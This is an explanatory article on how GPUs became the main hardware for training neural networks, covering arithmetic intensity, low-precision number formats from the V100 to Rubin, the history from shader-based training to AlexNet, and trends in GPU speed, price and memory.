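Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation does for each byte it moves to or from memory. It determines whether a chip can get anywhere near its peak speed, according to a rule known as the roofline, which Berkeley Lab's *NVIDIA Roofline intro* expresses as the lesser of two limits:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

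The two limits are equal when the intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. For the V100 this is (125 × 10^12) ÷ (900 × 10^9), or about 139 operations per byte. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares the example layer at batch sizes of 512 and 1. The times below are calculated from its figures, assuming the GPU moves each number only once.

| | Batch of 512 | Single example |
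|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4.3 billion | 8.4 million |
| Bytes moved | 13.6 million | 8.4 million |
| Operations per byte | 315 | 1 |
| Time for arithmetic | 34 microseconds | 0.07 microseconds |
| Time for memory | 15 microseconds | 9.3 microseconds |
| Limit | Arithmetic | Memory |

The batch of 512 takes less than four times as long as the single example because the GPU has to read all 4.2 million weights either way. With one example, it can reach less than 1% of its peak speed. Each cell of Carnegie Mellon's Warp held ten examples for the same reason.

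The same calculation explains the choice of tile size. The V100's L2 cache delivers 3.1 terabytes per second, so the SMs must do at least 40 operations per byte read from it to keep the tensor cores busy. Tiles of 128 × 128 allow 64 operations per byte, but tiles of 64 × 64 allow only 32.

Some steps of a network always have low arithmetic intensity. Replacing negative values with zero, a common step between layers, does 0.25 operations per byte, and rescaling a layer's outputs does fewer than 10. Tensor cores cannot speed up either step. In one example from Nvidia, making the matrix step six times as fast made the whole sequence of steps less than twice as fast. Ivanov and colleagues found that matrix multiplication took 61% of the time in training BERT, so even infinitely fast tensor cores would have made training only 2.6 times as fast.

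High arithmetic intensity does not help if there is too little parallel work. Nvidia's guide gives the example of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations. Its intensity is 1,000 operations per byte, but it leaves nearly the whole GPU idle.

### From the V100 to Rubin

Nvidia has since increased peak speed mainly by adding narrower number formats, bigger tensor cores and more silicon. Each format has a sign bit, exponent bits for the number's size and mantissa bits for its digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, BF16 has 8 and 7, and E4M3, the most common FP8 format, has 4 and 3. FP4 has 2 and 1, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

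Halving the number of bits in a number format more than halves the area of the multiplier. Dally gives areas of 7,700 square micrometres for an FP32 multiplier and 1,640 for a 16-bit one made with the same manufacturing process.

The table shows peak speeds without sparsity, in teraFLOP/s. The last column is the 16-bit peak divided by memory bandwidth.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte needed |
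|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | – | 2.0 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.4 | 290 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 310 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 210 |

Sparsity, which Nvidia introduced with the A100, doubles the advertised speed of most of these chips. The GPU stores only two of every four consecutive values, along with their positions. This works best after training, when the developer can choose which weights to remove. Rubin's advertised speed of 50 petaFLOP/s is for running models in FP4 with sparsity. For training, Nvidia lists 35 petaFLOP/s without sparsity.

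High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the data. It consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU, which allows short and numerous connections. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs of 2013 to 2015 had 384 data wires to their memory, while the P100 and V100 had 4,096. Each wire on the V100 carries less than 2 gigabits per second, but together they deliver 900 gigabytes per second. The latest version, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection. Nvidia gave a bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes per second in its description of Rubin's architecture, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis expected early shipments to reach closer to 20 because suppliers were struggling with the required speed. Nvidia's specifications now list 19.2.

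The last change is the amount of silicon. A chip factory projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer through a mask, and the mask limits the size of a single die, or piece of silicon. The V100, at 815 square millimetres, was already close to that limit. Blackwell therefore joins two dies of the maximum size in one package. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) gives the speed of the link between them as 10 terabytes per second, faster than the package's connection to its memory, so programs can treat the pair as one GPU. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, some Nvidia boards of the 2010s also carried two GPU dies, but the link between them was comparatively slow. Rubin also has two dies, with 224 SMs, 896 tensor cores and 336 billion transistors, compared with 21 billion transistors in the V100.

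Rubin's speed advantage over earlier GPUs depends heavily on the number format. It is 8 times as fast as the V100 in FP32 and 32 times as fast in 16-bit matrix multiplication, and its FP4 speed is 280 times the V100's 16-bit speed. Compared with Blackwell, it is only 60% faster in 16-bit formats but 250% faster in FP8 and FP4. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, but developers who stay with BF16 cannot expect a reduction close to that.

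Narrow formats also make it more likely that memory bandwidth will limit a calculation's speed. Rubin needs about 1,800 operations per byte to reach its FP4 peak. With FP4 inputs and 16-bit outputs, the example layer with its batch of 512 would perform around 630. Arithmetic limited this calculation on the V100, but on Rubin it would spend most of its time waiting for memory, so Rubin needs larger layers or larger batches.

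### How training survives low precision

On a GPU that used 4 bits for everything, small weight changes would be lost, as they were on ETANN. Even in BF16, the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, apply the updates to that copy, and round it to the narrow format only for the matrix multiplications.

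FP16 can also round small gradients to zero. Its smallest positive value is about 6 × 10^-8, so a gradient of 10^-8 becomes zero. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss, which measures the error, by a number such as 1,024 before the backward pass. Every gradient is then 1,024 times as large, so the gradient of 10^-8 becomes about 10^-5, which FP16 can represent. The software divides the gradients by 1,024 in FP32 before updating the weights. If a gradient becomes too large for FP16, the software usually skips that update and tries a smaller multiplier. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so it rarely needs loss scaling.

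FP8 and FP4 have such a narrow range that one multiplier for the whole network is not enough. The standard remedy is to divide each matrix by a scale that brings its largest value to the top of the format's range, but this works badly if the matrix has outliers. The largest number FP4 can represent is 6, so a matrix whose largest value is 60 needs a scale of 10, and every value below 2.5 then rounds to zero. If each small block of numbers has its own scale, an outlier reduces the precision of only the values in its block.

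The Chinese company DeepSeek used block scales to train its language model DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a separate scale for each group of 128 layer inputs and each 128 × 128 square of weights. The engineers also found that the tensor cores of the H800, the version of the H100 that they used, kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. At that precision, a running total of 1,000 can change only in steps of about 0.06, so smaller products have no effect. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to the ordinary lanes after every 128 products and added them there in FP32.

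DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the comparisons between tokens, in BF16 or FP32. It tested the method by training two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens each. The error stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result, less than the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek-V3 was larger and processed 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reported no BF16 run at that scale.

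*Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepSeek-V3 as the first successful industrial-scale use of FP8. But *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own matrix routines if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough, and that new methods may work only for the models and settings on which their developers tuned them. DeepSeek asked chip makers for tensor cores that could add more precisely and apply block scales themselves, and Blackwell's can apply block scales.

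*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit numbers. In the NVFP4 format, each block of 16 values shares an FP8 scale, and one FP32 scale applies to the whole matrix. The older MXFP4 format has blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. If the largest value in a block is 6.5, MXFP4 has to use a scale of 2, which reduces that value to 3.25 and leaves the two largest 4-bit values, 4 and 6, unused. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 36% more training text to match NVFP4.

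The format alone was not enough, and training failed when Nvidia used FP4 in every layer. The researchers kept 16% of the main layers in BF16 and added three techniques:

- Stochastic rounding removes a bias from the gradients. A value of 0.1 would normally always round to 0. With stochastic rounding it becomes 0.5 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average is still 0.1.
- A Hadamard transform adds and subtracts the 16 values of a group in different combinations, which spreads an outlier across the group. The software transforms both matrices, and the effect cancels out in their product.
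- Square blocks keep the weights consistent. The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction, so with blocks along the rows, the same weight could round to one value in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. A shared scale for each 16 × 16 square prevents this.

The FP4 model's error on unseen text was within 1% of an FP8 version's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model scored 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points lower on two programming tests, which Nvidia suspects was partly noise. Because error falls slowly with compute, closing the 1.5% gap would take roughly a third more compute at the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured. That would cancel much of FP4's two- to threefold speed advantage over FP8. Nvidia found that switching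 to BF16 for the last part of training reduced the gap.

The speed advantage is also much smaller in practice. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens with NVFP4. Training was about 20% faster than in BF16, although the peak speed of Blackwell GPUs is four to six times as high in FP4. One would expect a gain of this size if only about a fifth of the running time had benefited fully. Only the main matrix multiplications ran in FP4, and finding scales and rounding numbers also takes time. Larger models have larger matrices and should gain more, but the gain has to be measured because it can't be calculated from the FP4 peak alone.

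### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally calculates that a single Nvidia chip became about 1,000 times as fast at running neural networks between 2012 and 2022. The K20X of 2012 had a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 has a peak of 4,000 trillion. Dally divides the gain into four factors:

16 (number format) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

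The total is correct, but it compares FP32 on the older chip with sparse 8-bit arithmetic on the newer one. A fairer comparison for training is FP32 in 2012 with BF16 without sparsity in 2022, which makes the H100 250 times as fast. It is 500 times as fast with FP8, but only about 17 times as fast if both chips use FP32. The H100 uses 700 watts, compared with 235 for the K40, a close relative of the K20X, so the 1,000-fold gain is about 340-fold per watt.

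The individual factors are less certain than the total. The factor of 16 for number format probably reflects the size of the multipliers, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of bits. But on Nvidia's recent chips, halving the number of bits has usually only doubled the peak speed. At that rate, going from 32 bits to 8 would account for a factor of 4 and sparsity for a further factor of 2, leaving a factor of about 127 for everything else.

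The factor of 2.5 for manufacturing looks too small, even though The Next Platform notes that it includes higher clock speeds as well as smaller transistors. FP32 speed tripled in about four years, from 5 teraFLOP/s on the K40 to 15.7 on the V100, through more lanes and a faster clock, without tensor cores or narrower formats. Larger dies and denser transistors each contributed part of that gain.

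The gain from the P100 to the V100 is easier to break into factors. Peak 16-bit speed rose 5.9-fold, from 21.2 to 125 teraFLOP/s. The number of SMs grew from 56 to 80, a factor of 1.43, and the clock rate rose by 3%. Each SM could also do four times as many 16-bit operations per cycle because of its tensor cores, which execute matrix instructions. These instructions were the largest factor, as Dally's breakdown suggests. But each tensor core adds many multipliers, and smaller transistors made room for them on the chip. The factor of 12.5 that Dally attributes to complex instructions therefore includes some gains that depended on better manufacturing.

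In 2024 Dally extended the comparison to Blackwell, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second in sparse FP4, five times the H100's speed and about 5,000 times the K20X's. Using FP4 doubled the speed and adding a second die doubled it again, so each die was only 25% faster than the H100 in the same format.

Nvidia and others call this rapid improvement Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the law mixes number formats from FP16 down to FP4, which makes progress look almost twice as fast as they find it to be. They also consider it implausible that formats can keep getting narrower. Rubin kept Blackwell's FP4 format and two dies. Its 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell in FP4 came partly from tensor cores that do twice as much per clock cycle.

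## How training moved to GPUs between 2004 and 2012

By 2004 the clock speeds of ordinary processors had almost stopped rising. Graphics cards for games already did many calculations in parallel, but their makers had designed them only to draw pictures, so the first researchers to run neural networks on them had to express the arithmetic as drawing operations.

### Networks disguised as graphics

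To draw a scene, a graphics card ran a short program called a pixel shader once for each pixel and used the result as the pixel's colour. The shader could read from textures, the images that games wrap around objects, but it could write only to its own pixel.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored a layer's weights in one texture and a batch of inputs in another, then had the card draw a rectangle covering the screen. For the pixel in row 3 and column 5, for example, the shader multiplied row 3 of the weights by column 5 of the inputs, element by element, and the sum of the products became the pixel's colour. The finished picture was the matrix product, which served as a texture for the next layer.

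In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used a GPU to run a neural network that searched images for text by examining the 11 × 11 pixels around each point. It ran about 20 times as fast on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro as on a CPU whose model they did not name. The card spent almost nine-tenths of its time creating textures. They had trained the network beforehand, so the experiment did not test training on a GPU.

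Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a neural network on a GPU. At least one of them had worked on failed projects with analogue chips and parallel computers, and they wanted hardware that would not become obsolete. High-end graphics cards cost $200 to $500, and each new generation was faster and could still run the old programs.

Their network had one hidden layer of up to 1,000 units and learned to recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Training required about 20 shaders, the small programs that run on a graphics card. Data moved very slowly from the card back to the computer, so they kept the weights on the card and sent images to it in batches of 1,000.

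An ATI Radeon X800 trained the largest network seven times as fast as a basic program on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. But the card used only 24-bit arithmetic, which lost small weight changes, and the trained network made twice as many errors. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra used 32 bits and matched the CPU's accuracy, at 3.3 times the speed of the basic program. Intel's mathematics library made the same CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the GeForce was then only 1.5 times as fast as the CPU. On a network with 200 hidden units, the CPU running Intel's library was faster than the GeForce. Even on the largest network, the GeForce did only about a billion FLOP/s, roughly a quarter of GF11's speed in 1989.

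Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, extended the approach to convolutional networks. They copied each image patch that a filter would cover into its own row of a large matrix. This duplicated many pixels but turned the whole layer into one matrix multiplication. With a tuned matrix library, the CPU trained 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as with ordinary code. The GPU trained 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary CPU code, which made it only about a third faster than the tuned CPU.

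Long sums needed several drawing passes because a shader could not exchange results with its neighbours. According to a summary by OpenGenus, the program added neighbouring values in groups of about ten in each pass, so summing 1,000 numbers took three passes, each with a fixed overhead. The networks learned to recognise characters with error rates below 1.2%.

### CUDA and the first large networks

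In 2007 Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, a C-like language for programming its GPUs. *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP*, a 2008 paper, describes the earlier need to master graphics shading languages as a problem for programmers. With CUDA, programmers could write ordinary instructions for thousands of threads. Threads in the same block could exchange partial sums through shared memory, so computing a long sum no longer required rendering a series of images. Nvidia also supplied a matrix library, so many users didn't have to write the hardest routines themselves.

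Moving data to and from the card was still slow. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the calculation took 0.5% of that time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card during training and loaded examples in large batches.

The Stanford group trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns in unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. With an Nvidia GTX 280, which had 240 arithmetic lanes and 1 gigabyte of memory, they could train a 100-million-parameter network in about a day instead of several weeks. On single layers, the card was 12.9 to 72.6 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running a tuned matrix library.

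The highest speed-ups came largely from the CPU slowing down on larger layers. The GPU was 16 times as fast as the CPU on a layer with 4.2 million weights and 68 times as fast on one with 37 million. Raina and colleagues attribute this increase to the larger matrices, which give a GPU more parallel work. But in their timings, the GPU's speed per weight rose by only 18%, while the CPU's fell by 72%. Had the CPU kept its earlier speed, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast as the CPU on the larger layer.

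Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto also began using CUDA. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, reported that convolutions ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on a 2.4-gigahertz Core 2 Duo. The same year, after good results in speech recognition, Hinton told an audience of machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But demand for CUDA was weak, and downloads fell for three years after 2009.

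### Old networks on a new card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether a plain network needed better methods or just more computation. They used fully connected layers and ordinary backpropagation, updating the weights after every image. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. A GTX 280 GPU trained it in 114.5 hours, about 40 times as fast as their Core 2 Quad CPU would have. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record, set by a more complex method, was 0.39%. A year later the same group reached 0.31% by combining several networks.

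Training took more than 10^15 weight updates, or over 6 × 10^15 FLOP, at least 2,500 times as much as LeNet-5. This is close to a direct test of whether the networks of the 1980s lacked only computing power. The old method succeeded, but it also relied on a newer technique. Before each pass, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 images, so the network rarely processed the same image twice. Without this, a network with so many weights could have memorised the training set.

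Larger networks did not always do better. One with nine hidden layers and 8.9 million weights trained for almost as long as the best network but had an error rate of 0.44%, higher than that of a network with 6.7 million weights. Cireşan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

### How much faster GPUs really were

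The reported speed-ups depend as much on the CPU program as on the GPU:

| Experiment | GPU | CPU baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, running only | Radeon 9700 Pro | Unnamed CPU | 20 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Pentium 4, basic code | 3.3 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Pentium 4, Intel library | 1.5 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Not named | Ordinary code | 3.1–4.1 |
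| Raina and colleagues, single layers | GTX 280 | Dual-core CPU, tuned library | 12.9–72.6 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 280 | Core 2 Quad | 40 |

In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tuned 14 common calculations for both a GTX 280 GPU and a four-core Core i7-960 CPU, and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average. In matrix multiplication, the GPU reached 364 billion FLOP/s and the CPU 94 billion, a ratio of 3.9. The ratio was 2.8 for convolution and about 5 for two calculations limited by memory bandwidth. In one fluid simulation, tuning the CPU program reduced the GPU's speed advantage from an earlier claim of 114 times to 5 times.

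Lee and colleagues all worked for Intel, which had a commercial interest in a small gap between GPUs and CPUs. Their GPU dated from June 2008 and their CPU from October 2009, as bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) pointed out, and Nvidia already had a newer generation. But leaving out the time needed to move data to the card favoured the GPU. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) reported on a Georgia Tech study, independent of Intel, that also examined the limits of GPU acceleration.

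Nvidia replied that only expert programmers could get such speeds from a multi-core CPU. HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* agreed that ordinary programmers might not match Intel's tuning, but argued that parallel programming was just as hard on a GPU. Cireşan's group had to write its own routines for the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates, and design them carefully to suit the card's memory.

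A fair comparison of the chips themselves uses well-tuned code on both, but a researcher choosing a computer also had to consider how much programming each would need. If a network consisted mainly of matrix multiplications, Intel and Nvidia both supplied fast libraries, and the researcher could realistically expect the GPU speedup of about 4 times that Lee reported. For anything else, the researcher had to write the fast code and choose which chip to write it for.

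Cireşan's group considered it hard to divide their network's training among CPU cores, and the CPU's vector instructions could speed it up by at most a factor of four, so the CPU baseline was probably far from its limit. The weights were updated after every image, so each was reused little, and the GPU's forward pass already used 115 of the card's 141 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Lee's factor of 5 for bandwidth-limited work is therefore the closest guide to the GPU's advantage over a well-tuned CPU.

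At that factor, a CPU would have taken about 24 days to train the best network, instead of five on the GPU. At the reported factor of 40, it would have taken more than six months. All five networks in the study took 15 days of GPU time, and would have taken ten weeks with a tuned CPU program or more than a year and a half with the original one. Intel's result makes the GPU's advantage look much smaller, but a fivefold speedup from a card costing a few hundred dollars was still a good reason to buy one.

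### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, gave researchers a much harder test than handwritten digits. Fei-Fei Li began the project at Princeton in 2007 and published it in 2009. Understanding AI reports that Li and a student expected the labelling to take more than 18 years, but finished in two after hiring workers through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk. From 2010 an annual contest used a smaller set with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images.

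*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

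The team trained each network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The weights took up only about 0.24 gigabytes in 32-bit format, but training also had to store gradients and the intermediate results for a whole batch of images. According to the team's contest slides, training used about 2 gigabytes on each card, or about 4 in total, which was more than one card could hold.

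The researchers therefore put half of the filters in each convolutional layer on each card. To limit traffic, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. For example, filters in the third layer took input from both cards, while those in the fourth took input only from their own card. Meanwhile, the CPU loaded and prepared the next images so that the GPUs did not have to wait.

The slides give 630 million connections, and the network made about 90 passes through the training images:

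training compute ≈ 6 × 630 × 10^6 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP

That is about 170,000 times as much as LeNet-5 needed in 1998. The two cards together averaged about 860 billion FLOP/s over five and a half days.

### Hardware, data and methods

AlexNet's result was not due to the dataset alone. The 2010 and 2011 contest winners used support vector machines, a different learning method, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner. The 2012 runner-up had access to the same training images as AlexNet.

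A network of AlexNet's size also needed the contest's large training set. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that it overfitted badly, learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. They also had to train it on random crops and mirror images of the originals. Li's previous dataset, Caltech 101, had only 9,000 images, less than 1% as many as the contest's training set.

AlexNet's basic design and backpropagation dated from the 1980s, but the team made two important changes to the training. First, they used units that output zero for negative inputs and passed positive inputs through unchanged. In a smaller test, a network with these units learned about six times as fast as one with the older S-shaped function. At that rate, training AlexNet with the older units would have taken about five weeks, which was slow but still possible. The second change, dropout, switched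 off a random half of the units in two layers for each training example. It reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it also depended on having spare computing power.

At the speed LeNet-5's processor achieved in 1998, training AlexNet would have taken about 1,300 years. But most of the improvement since then was available on CPUs too. If the Core i7 in Intel's study had sustained its matrix multiplication speed throughout training, it would have finished in about 50 days, only nine times as long as the two GPUs took.

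Organisations that could afford them could also use CPU clusters. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 Google machines with 16,000 CPU cores. A result like AlexNet's therefore needed both better data and better hardware, but by 2012 the hardware did not have to be a GPU. AlexNet's two graphics cards made the work affordable for a three-person university team and let the team try a new design every week.

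## How fast GPU speed, price and memory have changed

In 2012, each of AlexNet's two GPUs averaged about 430 billion FLOP/s during training. Twelve years later, each H100 that trained Llama 3 averaged about 400 trillion, more than 900 times as much, which is a doubling every 1.2 years. Published trends for GPUs range from a doubling every 0.8 years to one every four years or more, mostly because they measure different things.

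### Growth rates for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT, collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, from 60-watt cards to the 1,100-watt B300. To each measure, such as speed or price, they fitted a curve of constant exponential growth:

value = a × e^(b × t)

Here t is the year, a sets the starting level and b sets the growth rate. The logarithm of the value follows a straight line with slope b, so linear regression can estimate b. Annual growth is e^b − 1, and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ b. For 16-bit speed across all 102 GPUs, b is about 0.484, so speed grew by 62.3% a year and doubled every 1.43 years.

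They also fitted a trend to a sample of 18 top GPUs. For each year, they took the GPU with the highest average peak speed across 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, provided they could find its launch price.

| Measure | All GPUs: growth per year | All GPUs: doubling time (years) | Fastest each year: growth per year | Fastest each year: doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 | 68.7% | 1.32 |
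| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 | 57.8% | 1.52 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 | 29.8% | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 | 29.6% | 2.68 |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 | 22.7% | 3.39 |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 8.45 |

The fastest GPUs improved more quickly than the whole range, but their price and power also rose more quickly. Their speed grew very regularly, and the fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of 16-bit speed. The line fitted to the power of all 102 GPUs accounts for only 16% of the variation. Sixty of them use between 200 and 300 watts, because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300. The 15-year doubling time for power is therefore a poor guide to the largest chips, which went from 171 watts for the Tesla C870 of 2007 to 1,100 for the B300. Speed per watt rose about 1,000-fold between those two chips.

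The names of the 16-bit and 32-bit speed trends are slightly misleading because each trend combines two number formats. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit trend begins with 32-bit speeds, and part of its growth comes from the change of format. In 2020, the 32-bit trend switches from the speed of ordinary FP32 lanes to that of tensor cores using TF32, a format with the range of FP32 but only the precision of FP16.

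The trend is much slower for ordinary FP32 lanes alone. Their peak speed rose from 0.35 teraFLOP/s on the C870 to the 130 Nvidia lists for Rubin, a factor of about 370 in 19 years, or a doubling every 2.2 years. Rubin's 4,000 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit formats is about 11,400 times the C870's FP32 peak, which is a doubling every 1.4 years. Tensor cores and lower-precision formats therefore multiplied the gain by about 30.

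Much of that extra gain came when Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold in nine years, or a doubling every 1.8 years.

### Huang's law

Huang's law is the best-known claim about GPU progress, but it has no fixed formula. In a 2022 study of GPU prices, Epoch AI quotes the original version as a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. In 2024 Jensen Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain over eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert this to growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

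The 1,000-fold gain is from the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16, to Blackwell, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Without sparsity, Blackwell's speed is half that, and its 16-bit speed is a quarter of the remainder, or 2,500 teraFLOP/s. This is about 130 times the P100's speed, a doubling every 1.1 years. The original law would have predicted a factor of about 170 over eight years, so it was fairly close for this period.

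The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. The P100 was the last flagship without tensor cores, which raised 16-bit speed almost sixfold in the next generation. If the comparison starts a year later with the V100, the gain is 20-fold in seven years, a doubling time of 1.6 years.

Claimed gains for whole systems can be far larger. In 2026 Nvidia advertised a 40-million-fold gain in compute over ten years, a figure Mujtaba repeats in the headline of *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. A Rubin GPU's highest advertised speed is 50,000 teraFLOP/s, about 2,600 times the P100's. If the comparison starts with the P100, the remaining factor of about 15,000 can come only from putting more GPUs in the system.

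### What a dollar buys

A faster chip makes training cheaper only if its price rises by less than its speed. For the fastest GPUs, 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year and price by 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew by about 37%. Across all GPUs with a known price, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit calculations and 31% for 32-bit ones.

Epoch AI's 2022 study covered 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Their FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or about 33% a year, almost the same as the MIT result. The estimates for speed alone differ much more, at 35% a year in Epoch AI's study and 51% in MIT's. MIT looked only at data-centre GPUs and counted their tensor cores. Those chips sped up more quickly than GPUs in general, but they also became more expensive, so dividing by price removes most of the difference.

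The choice of chips also changed the result within Epoch AI's study. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for well-known machine learning models, and 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month. Epoch AI suspected that the first trend was faster partly because laboratories spent more on top GPUs over time, which would make the hardware seem to improve faster than it did. The estimate for those 26 GPUs was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 3.13 years.

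Fits like these weight every model equally, regardless of how many were sold. Epoch AI has since produced an estimate that weights 24 AI chips by how much buyers spent on them in each quarter. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Blackwell chips. Because growth was so uneven, the annual rate depends on the method used to calculate it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, or 40% a year.

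This newer estimate measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, as US export rules do. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit numbers (989 teraFLOP/s) or 8-bit numbers (1,979 teraFLOP/s), so switching to the shorter format doesn't count as progress. But Rubin scores 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and 140,000 with 4-bit numbers (FP4), because its FP4 speed is nearly nine times its 16-bit speed. The measure therefore removes only part of the effect of shorter formats.

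Epoch AI's comparison of the GB300 with the P100 shows how much this matters. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. On the bit-based measure, it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Performance per dollar therefore rose 49% a year over nine years, the same as the recent trend. In 16-bit arithmetic alone, the GB300 is about 106 times as fast and delivers about 19 times the performance per dollar. That is a rise of 39% a year, close to MIT's 41%.

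Prices are harder to establish than speeds. Nvidia usually doesn't announce retail prices for its top data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers paid, which for an H100 was $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. This fall alone improved the H100's speed per dollar by 15%, which a trend based on launch prices would miss.

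Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies paid to have them made. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. An outside customer would get less per dollar from the TPU, because the calculation leaves out Google's profit margin. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, delivers only 0.32 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. The average therefore depends on who is buying as well as on the technology.

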